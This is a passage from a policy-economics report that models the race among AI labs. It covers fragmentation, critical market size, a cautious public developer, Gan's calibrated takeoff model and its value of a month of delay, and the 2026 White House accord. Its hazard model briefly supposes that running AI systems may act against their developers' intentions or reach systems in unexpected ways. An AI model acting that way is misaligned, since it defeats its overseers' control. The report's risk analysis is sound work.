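
| Labs | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Average wait | Payoff per lab (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | 0.42 |
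| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 0.12 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 3.8 years | −0.06 |
| 6 | 27.9% | 3.6 years | −0.12 |

With more labs, AGI arrives sooner even though the industry's total budget is unchanged, because each lab moves some of its share from safety to speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this effect fragmentation. A single lab has nobody to beat, so it hurries only because it discounts the future. In this example, most of the increase in risk comes from the second and third labs, and a fourth adds only 1.5 points.

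If the fourth lab instead brings new money, as much as each of the other three has, the wait falls from 48 months to 34. The risk is about the same as when the four labs share a fixed pool, so the main effect of new money here is the shorter wait. The 26.6 percent risk does not yet include any harm from losing those 14 months.

### The critical market size

With three labs, the payoff in the table is exactly zero. With more, each lab expects to lose from the race but still takes part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

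In the smaller model, setting U to zero gives a critical size of

n = 2 + 1/L

The critical size is four labs if a disaster is half as bad as a win is good, and three if it is just as bad. As L grows, the critical size falls towards two, so labs that take disaster seriously can be in a losing race even with very few competitors.

Wioletta Dziuda, who wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* with two other economists, explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda teaches, why firms stay in the market. A catastrophe would affect them whether they stayed or left, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This reasoning can hold even when every lab expects to lose. In the example of four labs sharing a fixed pool, each expects to lose about 0.06. A lab that quit while the other three carried on would expect to lose about 0.18, because it would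 still face most of the danger but have no chance of winning the prize. If all four quit, each would get zero.

Tan finds a similar result for two rivals that choose when to invest, and calls the conditions behind it the "suicide region". In this region, competitive pressure makes firms deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan concludes that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not necessarily restrain them. In the smaller model, a worse disaster does make each lab more careful, but not enough to make the race worthwhile.

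This may be why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, suggests that firms may support regulation because common constraints would relieve the pressure to give up safety. A lab's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the lab is unusually careful, since an ordinary lab in a race above the critical size would want the rule too.

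### Why extra resources can help or harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every lab more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but reduces the risk of disaster when the race is smaller than the critical size and increases it when the race is larger. The smaller model has the same property. Extra resources shorten the wait, so each lab gives more weight to how the race ends. Below the critical size, the outcome is good on average, so labs have less reason to hurry and shift some of their spending to safety. Above it, the outcome is bad on average, and a lab can do better than that average only by winning, so it spends more on speed.

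Doubling each lab's resources lowers the risk from 22.6 to 21.8 percent when there are two labs that each start with a third of the original pool, but raises it from 28.5 to 28.9 percent when there are six such labs. The changes are small partly because risk in this model depends on the share of spending that goes to safety. If it depended on the total amount spent on safety, extra money would do more to make each lab safe.

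Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. In the table, merging three labs into two lowers the risk by about 3 points and adds half a year to the wait. The support is harder to justify, because doubling the two labs' resources removes less than 1 point of risk but cuts the average wait from 6.6 years to 3.4. Unless the lost 3.2 years are nearly worthless, the two labs would be safer with less money.

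### Promising to go slower

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its commitment slows its rivals. In the smaller model with four labs and a fixed pool, if one lab commits to spending 23 percent on speed instead of 26.5, the others reduce their share slightly, to 26.1 percent, and the overall risk drops to 25.4 percent. All four labs are better off, but the one that made the commitment gains least, and committing to 20 percent would leave it slightly worse off than making no commitment. A lab that cares only about its own payoff would therefore commit to only a very modest reduction.

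A new lab's promise to be careful works in this kind of model because firms choose their speed only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, and they are more tempted to stop cooperating when rivals see their internal progress only after a delay. The promise may therefore have little effect on rivals that can see only the lab's released products.

### A cautious public developer

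Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments by entering the race. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris also reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

The smaller model gives an exact condition for the second effect. Let B be what an average private lab would get if the public developer won, allowing for the chance of disaster. The private labs become more careful if B exceeds U, the value to them of the existing race. Above the critical size, U is negative, so even a public win that gave the private labs nothing could be an improvement if it was safe enough. Below the critical size, the labs expect to gain from racing, and a public rival that might win makes them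 hurry unless it would share enough of the benefits.

In the three-lab example, adding a public developer could slightly raise or lower the labs' spending on speed. Suppose the developer has as much money as each lab but spends only 10 percent of it on speed. If its safe success would be worth nothing to the labs, they raise the share they spend on speed from 25 to 25.3 percent. If it would be worth half as much to them as winning themselves, they lower that share to 24 percent. The developer could make its success worth that much to the labs by licensing its technology to everyone.

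The effect also depends on whether the entrant brings new resources or takes them from existing labs. The next table compares possible fourth developers in the three-lab race, each with the same budget as every other developer. "Existing labs" means that the entrant's budget comes equally from the other three. In every case, developers gain nothing from another's safe win. The careful private lab thinks a disaster is three times as bad as its rivals do, and chooses its own speed share.

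| Fourth developer | Source of its budget | Its own risk | Average wait | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 48 months | 25.0% |
| Ordinary lab | New money | 26.6% | 34 months | 26.6% |
| Ordinary lab | Existing labs | 26.5% | 45 months | 26.5% |
| Careful private lab | New money | 18.0% | 38 months | 24.3% |
| Careful private lab | Existing labs | 17.5% | 51 months | 24.2% |
| Public developer at 10% | New money | 10.0% | 42 months | 23.5% |
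| Public developer at 10% | Existing labs | 10.0% | 56 months | 23.5% |

The overall risk here covers only how dangerous the winner's AI is, not any harm from AGI arriving sooner. If new money funds the public developer, it removes 1.5 points of risk but brings AGI forward by 6 months, so it does net harm if each lost month adds more than a quarter of a point. If its budget comes from the existing labs, it removes the same 1.5 points and also delays AGI by 8 months. A government would therefore do better to requisition computing power from the private labs, or to buy chips they would have bought, than to pay for additional chips.

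### An entrant that needs revenue

The careful private lab does worse than the public developer even though it worries about disaster three times as much as its rivals. When funded with new money, it lowers the overall risk by only 0.7 points and brings AGI forward by 10 months. Adding it helps on balance only if a month of delay is worth less than about 0.07 points of risk. Its concern makes it spend more on safety, but it also fears losing to less careful rivals, so it still puts 18 percent of its spending into speed. The public developer does better because its speed share is fixed in advance.

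A private lab that took all its staff, chips and capital from the incumbents would avoid this problem, and would slow the race and make it safer. Few labs can do that, because founders usually look for investors everywhere, and a new lab with a popular product attracts money that might not otherwise have gone into AI. Rivals also have less to gain from a private lab's success than from a public developer's, because the private lab competes for their customers. This makes them less likely to respond by becoming more careful, unless the new lab shares its profits or technology.

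Customers also use computing power that could go to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator that limits how much service customers can lose. Moving computing power from customers to safety leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Moving it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that when finishing capability research sooner would greatly improve service, customers lose less if the computing power comes from their share alone.

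If full-speed development carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early in the takeoff period lowers it to 51 percent at Gan's baseline budget. A starting probability of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. A lab with a profitable product could therefore become much safer without falling behind.

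A new lab may find it harder than an established one to devote computing power to safety. Gan's lab already has its computing power, whereas an entrant has to fund its next data centre from revenue or investment. If it turns customers away to run safety experiments, it may have less computing power a year later, including for safety. It could instead take the computing power from capability research, but it would win less often and might find it harder to raise money.

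The entrant could protect its safety spending by fixing the share before it depends on revenue. Gan finds that, among rules that keep the share constant, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. Founders who wrote such a share into their first investor agreements would be closer to the public developer's position, and rivals would have more reason to believe them.

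## A calibrated race among three labs

The break-even formula needs a value for v, the risk that each lost month adds, and the examples so far have mostly assumed 2 percentage points. Gan calculates a value in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models a race among three labs during the takeoff period. Gan compares the labs' speed when they race with their speed under a common rule that limits how fast every lab can develop AI, then estimates how much of that difference one lab could make by slowing down alone.

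### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

As in Gan's model of safety spending, each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research moves the lab through the takeoff period and speeds up as the lab's AI gets better at doing it. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

The danger has two sources. What Gan calls state hazard comes from an AI that is already running, which has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. This hazard adds up for as long as a lab stays at a given level of capability. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. It depends on how much capability the lab gains, however long that takes. A slower lab therefore takes the same dangerous steps, but knows more about safety when it takes them.

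In symbols, let F be capability, which runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Let K be the lab's computing power, x the share that goes to capability research and s the share that goes to safety. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

The function φ(F) is the productivity of research with an AI of capability F, and Gan sets it ten times higher at the end of takeoff than at the start. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast. K doubles every six months, whatever the lab does.

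Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

where σ is 0.086. The bracket equals 1 when the lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, so it would continue even if s were zero. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, both before safety knowledge reduces them. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts every later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

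At what Gan calls full speed, a lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's example. Capability reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months, and Gan places three quarters of the hazard in the remaining 3 months.

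### The value of a month

Suppose a lab at full speed raises its research share from 50 to 51 percent. It finishes about 0.11 months sooner, and cumulative hazard over the takeoff period rises by about 0.009. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. This is the value of a month, V: the cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If H(x) is cumulative hazard at research share x, and τ(x) is the number of months saved per unit of extra research, then

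V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x)

An extra month at full speed lowers cumulative hazard by about 10.8 percent because the lab knows more at each later stage, but raises it by about 2.6 percent because the lab spends longer with dangerous systems.

When the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, a month worth 8.3 percent of cumulative hazard lowers that probability by about 2.1 percentage points, close to the 2 points in the earlier examples. But these are months of takeoff, so an entrant that makes takeoff start earlier without shortening it removes none of them. The months before takeoff have no value in Gan's model.

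The value of another month of delay falls as labs slow down, because by then safety knowledge has removed much of the hazard. A month is worth 5 percent when labs use 11 percent of their computing power for research, and 0.25 percent when they use 0.06 percent. Labs that weigh the benefits of delay against its drawbacks will therefore slow down until another month is no longer worth it to them.

### When a lab accepts another month

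Let N be the number of labs. Each has a business worth B if no catastrophe happens, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them. A lab that finishes after T months, and wins the prize with probability p, has an expected payoff of

(probability that no lab causes a catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

where r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent in the calibration.

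The probability p depends on how far ahead or behind the lab finishes. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three finish together. The prize's share of the labs' total value is π = Π/(Π + NB). Gan assumes π is a half, so with three labs the prize is worth 3B.

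Suppose three labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month later. Its chance of winning would fall from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which would lower its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Discounting would lower it by another 0.25 percent. The delay would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by only a third of V, because the lab's research causes a third of the hazard. The delay is worthwhile for the lab if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent.

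For any number of equal labs, the condition is

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule delays every lab together. The industry gets the full benefit of V, and no lab's chance of winning changes, so the only cost is discounting. Another month is worthwhile if

V ≥ r

In the calibration, racing labs therefore refuse any month of delay that removes less than 8.3 percent of cumulative hazard, while under a common rule they would accept a month that removes 0.25 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3. Another 0.5 points arise because a lab that slows down also makes its rivals safer but does not count their benefit, and the remaining 0.25 points come from discounting.

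### Racing compared with a common rule

These conditions determine how much research the labs do. Safety work uses 5 percent of computing power in every row of the table, so research can use at most 95 percent.

| Labs and rules | Research share | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
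| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent because computing power in the model doubles every six months and grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of the total is more computing power than the lab owned at the start. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, the same share would support much less research.

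Labs race because they compete for the prize and because they don't count the harm to everyone from their own research. Removing either cause would prevent most of the racing. If the prize went to a random lab, however late it finished, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted the harm to everyone from its own research, they would spend 3.1 percent on research and the risk would be 33 percent. Competition accounts for most of the risk, though this partly reflects the order in which Gan removes the two causes.

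Cutting the prize from three times B to B, with κ unchanged, also lowers the research share to 8.4 percent and the risk to 49 percent. This supports the case for a windfall clause like the one Bova and colleagues studied, but only if the clause shrinks the prize itself. A clause that took the same proportion of every lab's profits would leave π, and therefore the incentive to race, unchanged.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance every lab. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

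Foreign rivals also limit how long a common rule could last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a foreign program that starts six months behind and learns from the leader's advances. That program needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, so a purely domestic rule might achieve something closer to the 47 percent in the last row of the table than to 6 percent. Some domestic rules could even raise the global risk. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, slows the leader most late in takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

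### When each lab brings its own hazard

The figure of 81 percent for four labs may understate the harm from a new competitor. To isolate the effect on incentives, Gan divides a fixed hazard among the labs, so that each of four labs working at a given pace is less dangerous than each of three. A fourth lab then matters only because it changes how fast everyone goes. (Each lab still has its own computing power, whereas the labs in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model split a fixed pool of resources.)

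Gan also considers the alternative, in which every lab is as dangerous as each of the original three. A racing lab then accepts another month if

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB)

When the prize is three times B, the required value is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. Adding a fourth lab now slows the others slightly. Each lab is less likely to win the prize, so a larger share of what it would lose in a catastrophe is the business it would have kept whether or not it won.

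In this version, a newcomer increases the overall risk even though its rivals slow down a little, because it is one more lab that could cause a disaster. Gan reports that the risk rises with every lab added, from one to five. Interpolating between the published results gives a risk of roughly 83 percent for four labs and 87 percent for five.

### What one careful lab achieves

In Gan's model, a lab can be more careful than its rivals only by doing less capability research. The next table shows what happens when one of the three labs commits to a lower research share and the other two respond. Gan's formula for the contest gives the lab's chance of winning.

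| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Careful lab's chance of winning | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three labs did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

If the lab slows to the common-rule level, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring. Most of the drop comes from the careful lab no longer adding much danger itself. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their cut accounts for only about 4 points of the drop.

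The restraint also lowers the lab's own expected payoff by about a fifth under the model's payoff formula, even after counting its better chance of surviving. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because the rivals face less danger and have one fewer serious competitor. If all three labs slowed down together, every lab's payoff would more than triple. A lab that wants a common rule therefore has a strong argument for its rivals, but they would most like it to slow down first and alone.

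A lab that restrains itself more modestly, by cutting its research share from 50 to 10 percent and convincing its rivals that it has done so, lowers its expected payoff by only 1 or 2 percent. It still wins almost a fifth of the time, and the overall risk falls by 7 percentage points. A lab with even a slight concern for people outside the industry might accept that loss. Its investors might not, because the payoff stays nearly level only if they count the lower chance of a catastrophe as well as the lower chance of winning, and those who do not believe in the catastrophe would count only the lost sales.

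These figures are for a lab that was already in the race. They suggest that such a lab can reduce the risk by slowing down, but not that a new lab would reduce it by entering and going slowly, since even a slow entrant may add some danger.

### When rivals speed up instead

When one lab holds back, a rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with fewer serious competitors, its chance of winning moves closer to one half, where a month's lead changes that chance the most, so the rival gains more from speed.

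Gan finds that the first effect is larger, for small amounts of restraint, if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

If Π/B is below N(N − 2), rivals respond by speeding up. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down, the prize must be worth more than 3 times B with three labs and more than 8 times B with four. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly 3 times B, which is at the threshold, so rivals barely react to a small cut. They slow down after a large cut because their chance of winning has risen enough for the first effect to dominate.

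The acceleration is small near this boundary. Suppose there are three labs and the prize equals B. If one lab's restraint raises a rival's chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent, each month of lead becomes worth only about 3 percent more to that rival. This still complicates the case for shrinking the prize, because a smaller prize slows all the labs but can also make the others hurry when one lab shows restraint.

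In Jensen and colleagues' model, rivals cut corners to keep up with a favoured competitor, whereas in Gan's they may speed up because a competitor has dropped back. A careful lab cannot assume that others will follow its example just because they also fear disaster.

### Safety effort and the White House accord

Labs could also become safer by moving computing power from customers to safety research. If all three labs devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. This reduction of about 21 points is slightly larger than what one lab achieves by almost abandoning capability research.

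The reduction would be larger if the labs did not respond by racing faster. With safety research already lowering the hazard, an extra month of delay reduces it by less, while the reward for speed is unchanged. The labs therefore raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the maximum when a quarter of their computing power is reserved for safety. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent, according to an interpolation of Gan's results. Faster racing thus cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. Gan finds a similar loss of 26 to 34 percent if safety research becomes more productive. Under a common rule, the same 25 percent safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

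Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to put in place internal controls that monitor their models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

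The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

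Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because the labs can still choose their own speed. The audits may still reduce the risk if they increase the labs' safety spending or make it more effective. But the accord sets no minimum for safety research, so the fall to 53.6 percent illustrates what a large increase in safety effort could do and does not forecast the accord's effect. The model also cannot represent a good audit, such as one that finds a dangerous flaw before a lab deploys a system.

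Turning the accord's commitments into law would make them harder to abandon, but would still not limit speed. To do that, the AI Futures Project suggests that labs might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, a 5 percent capability research share at every lab brings the risk down to 40 percent even if safety stays at its usual 5 percent, and the extra safety research should lower it further. The AI Futures Project expects some of the published safety work to advance capabilities too, which would reduce the benefit.

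### Where the numbers come from

The results depend heavily on the 75 percent figure, a judgment that the AI Futures Project offered only "for the sake of example". Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff. If the starting figure is 25 percent, a common rule still makes the labs much safer, but it lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

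Gan works out how much labs learn from a month of safety research by using the AI Futures Project's other judgment, the fall to about 40 percent under a government cap on risk, and assuming the same figure for a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues. The two policies might have quite different effects, because a good assessor could, for example, make a lab withdraw a dangerous model, which a pause would not do. A 10 percent higher rate of learning lowers the value of a month at full speed by only 2 percent, so modest changes in this assumption have little effect on that value. But if safety research taught labs much less than Gan assumes, the case for slowing down would weaken.

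The speed of the race is also an input, because Gan chooses the strength of competition, κ, so that three racing labs use 50 percent of their computing power for research. The model therefore cannot confirm that three labs would race this fast, only that competition for the prize would have to be strong for them to do so. The results are sensitive to κ. If it were half as large, the labs would use 8 percent of their computing power for research and the risk would be 49 percent.

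Each lab also picks one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff. Real labs could begin at full speed and slow down when their systems became dangerous. The AI Futures Project would prefer this, because a constant limit on research adds most of its extra time early, when AI is less capable and the time is less useful. The labs in Gan's model cannot change speed, so they may be worse at avoiding disaster than real ones.

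Finally, Gan's model treats all labs as equally safe at the same speed, so it leaves out the careful entrant's main claim, that it is safer than its rivals. A rough extension of the model can include that difference. Suppose each lab brings its own hazard and a fourth lab joins the three. At the pace that Gan's formula implies for four identical labs, each of the original three produces a cumulative hazard of about 0.44. Together they produce 1.32, just below the 1.39 they produced before the fourth lab joined. The entrant can therefore add only about 0.06, or about a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, before the overall risk exceeds its original 75 percent. Each rival's chance is 36 percent. An entrant half as dangerous as its rivals would raise the overall risk to about 79 percent.

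An entrant that safe would have little reason to hold back, since its own research would add little danger. If it raced as fast as it could, its rivals would be less likely to win and would slow down slightly more. The entrant could then have up to about a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still break even. Each rival's chance would be about 35 percent, so the entrant would need a safety margin of roughly 25 points over each of them.

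## How takeoff speed and timelines change the required margin

Gan values a month at 8.3 percent, assuming that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Forecasters disagree about both numbers, and nobody has measured how much safety researchers learn in a month. The margin that a careful entrant needs depends on all three, and on whether the entrant's acceleration uses up months before takeoff or during it.

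### Fast and slow takeoffs

Gan reruns the three-lab race with full-speed takeoffs lasting 9 to 36 months. Full speed still means putting half of a lab's computing power into capability research, and it still carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The reward for finishing early, κ, stays at 0.075 a month.

| Takeoff at full speed | Research share when labs race | Takeoff when labs race | Catastrophe probability when labs race | Value of a month at full speed |
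|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7.0 months | 77% | 4.6% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | about 6.5% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26.0 months | 70% | about 9% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% | 10.4% |

(The values of a month for the 12- and 24-month takeoffs are estimates from Gan's other results.)

A month of delay reduces risk less in a short takeoff because the systems labs run during that month are more dangerous. The safety knowledge gained in that month cuts cumulative hazard by about 11 percent whether takeoff lasts 9 months or 18. But a 9-month takeoff has the same total danger in half the time, so an extra month of exposure adds 6.4 percent to cumulative hazard, compared with 2.6 percent in an 18-month takeoff.

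Racing labs in Gan's model refuse any month of delay worth less than about 8.3 percent. In a 9-month takeoff, a month of delay at full speed is worth much less than that, so labs speed up until they hit the 95 percent limit. In a 36-month takeoff, a month of delay is worth more than the threshold, so labs slow down until its value falls to 8.3 percent.

Racing as fast as possible adds fairly little risk in a short takeoff. Increasing the research share from 50 to 95 percent shortens a 9-month takeoff by two months and raises the risk by only 2 percentage points. In a 36-month takeoff, slowing down by just over three months lowers the risk by 9 points.

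The results for short takeoffs depend on keeping κ fixed. Gan's usual method of fitting κ to a 50 percent research share fails if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. In the 9-month version, the value of a month peaks when labs use 16 percent of their computing power for research, and falls as they go faster. A lab whose rivals are at 50 percent would do better by slowing almost to a stop or going as fast as it can, so the labs would not settle at 50 percent.

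Gan keeps κ fixed because it describes how the market rewards a head start, which need not depend on the length of takeoff. But a month's lead covers more progress in a fast takeoff, so it might be worth more to customers. This would not change the 9- and 12-month results, since labs are already at the limit, but in a slow takeoff κ might be lower and labs might race less than the table suggests.

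### From a month to a margin

As before, a month worth 8.3 percent of cumulative hazard changes the probability of survival by about 2.1 percentage points, because that probability is only 25 percent.

Gan also recalculates the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The value of a month falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, but the chance of survival is three times as high, so losing a month still means losing about 1.3 points.

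Suppose an entrant shortens takeoff by one month and has a 25 percent chance of winning. Its break-even margin is about 8 points in the high-risk case (2.1 divided by 0.25) and about 5 points in the low-risk case. These figures are this report's own calculation and combine two models with different assumptions. The break-even formula counts only the danger from the winner's AI, while Gan adds up the danger from every lab. If every lab can cause a catastrophe, the entrant must also make up for the danger it adds itself, so its margin must be larger than these figures.

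When the starting risk is lower, the required margin is smaller in percentage points but larger as a share of the risk. In the high-risk case, rivals have a 77 percent risk after the acceleration and the entrant's risk can be at most 69 percent, so its AI needs to be only about a tenth less dangerous than theirs. In the low-risk case, the figures are 26 and 21 percent, so the entrant's AI must be about a fifth less dangerous. Even if AI risk is low, then, a lab that is only slightly more careful than its rivals may not be careful enough.

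The same holds at still lower risks. With a 10 percent probability of catastrophe, a month is worth 0.63 percent, so the break-even margin is a little over 2 points, again about a fifth of the rivals' risk. But Gan's calibration fails when the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because labs would then put more than half of their computing power into research even if speed didn't help them win the prize.

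A lost month matters less when catastrophe is already very likely. In Gan's model, the value of a month at a given research share is proportional to cumulative hazard, so the resulting change in the probability of catastrophe peaks at about 2.2 percentage points when that probability is 63 percent. At 95 percent, the change is only 0.9 points.

An entrant's effect on takeoff may also depend on how long takeoff is. A slower takeoff gives people more time to make AI safe, so an entrant that always shortens takeoff by a ninth would remove more of that time. It would remove one month from a 9-month takeoff, two from an 18-month takeoff and four from a 36-month takeoff. With a 75 percent starting risk and a constant value of a month for each length, the break-even margins are about 4.5, 15 and 34 points.

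### How fast safety research works

Gan finds that the value of another month of delay first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. The value is low at both extremes because delay only adds risk if researchers learn nothing, and little danger is left to remove if they learn very quickly.

The next table uses Gan's results for three racing labs with an 18-month takeoff and the reward for speed held fixed. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, for one month of acceleration and a 25 percent win probability.

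| Learning rate compared with the baseline | Catastrophe probability when labs race | Cost of a lost month | Break-even margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 89% | under 0.9 points | under 4 points |
| Baseline | 75% | 2.1 points | 8 points |
| 1.25 times | 66% | 2.8 points | 11 points |
| 1.5 times | 59% | 3.4 points | 14 points |

Over this range, acceleration does more harm when safety research works better. The chance of survival is higher, so there is more to lose, and researchers would have learned more in each lost month. An entrant that believes alignment research is going well should therefore worry more about speeding up the field than one that believes the research is nearly hopeless.

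Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what pace a regulator should choose before finding out. Suppose the regulator promises to keep the industry's hazard below 4.9 percent a month and to delay no stage of AI progress by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system at the end of takeoff would have a hazard 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times to meet the limit. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the baseline learning rate, so they would need about 17 months.

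The regulator has 30 months, 18 for the full-speed takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. If researchers learn at less than 0.57 times the baseline rate, even spending all 30 months on safety research isn't enough, so no policy can meet both the safety requirement and the delay limit.

Gan proposes that labs learn first and develop later, spending a year with all their computing power on safety while capability stands still. Their computing power quadruples in that year, so they can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if the learning rate is at least 0.69 times the baseline. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at that rate and 2 percent at the baseline. Gan leaves the question open for rates between 0.57 and 0.69 times the baseline.

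A regulator could also let labs advance only while their hazard stays under the limit. Labs would then slow down more when safety research goes badly. They would fall 25 months behind if it progressed at half the baseline rate, and 52 months behind at a quarter of the baseline rate. A rival could exploit this delay. A fixed limit on research computing power would make the delay predictable, but the risk would then depend on how well safety research works.

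A fixed limit can even make catastrophe more likely. If researchers learn nothing, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power delays the end of takeoff by a year and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a year's pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. The pause helps because early systems are not very dangerous and labs have more computing power afterward, so they pass through the dangerous stages faster. Gan notes that the benefit of moving faster could disappear if the danger rises more than in proportion to speed. In the model, uncertainty about safety research is therefore a reason to delay early, before systems become dangerous.

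### Why months may differ in value

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. Amodei compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

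If Amodei is right, a lab did little harm by speeding up the field in 2023, but the same speedup does much more harm now.

In Gan's racing model, an extreme version of this view, safety knowledge starts at zero when takeoff begins, so the months before takeoff have no value. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If labs learned as fast before takeoff as during it, losing the last month before takeoff would raise cumulative hazard by about 12 percent, or 3 percentage points of probability. Losing a month during takeoff would raise it by less, because labs can learn before takeoff without being exposed to dangerous systems.

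Suppose an entrant makes takeoff start six months sooner and shortens it by a month. With a 75 percent starting risk and a 25 percent chance of winning, its break-even margin is 8 points if labs learn nothing useful before takeoff. If they learn a tenth as fast before takeoff as during it, the margin is 15 points, and if they learn half as fast, it is 40. A founder can therefore rely on Amodei's argument only if early safety work is nearly useless, not just somewhat less useful than work during takeoff.

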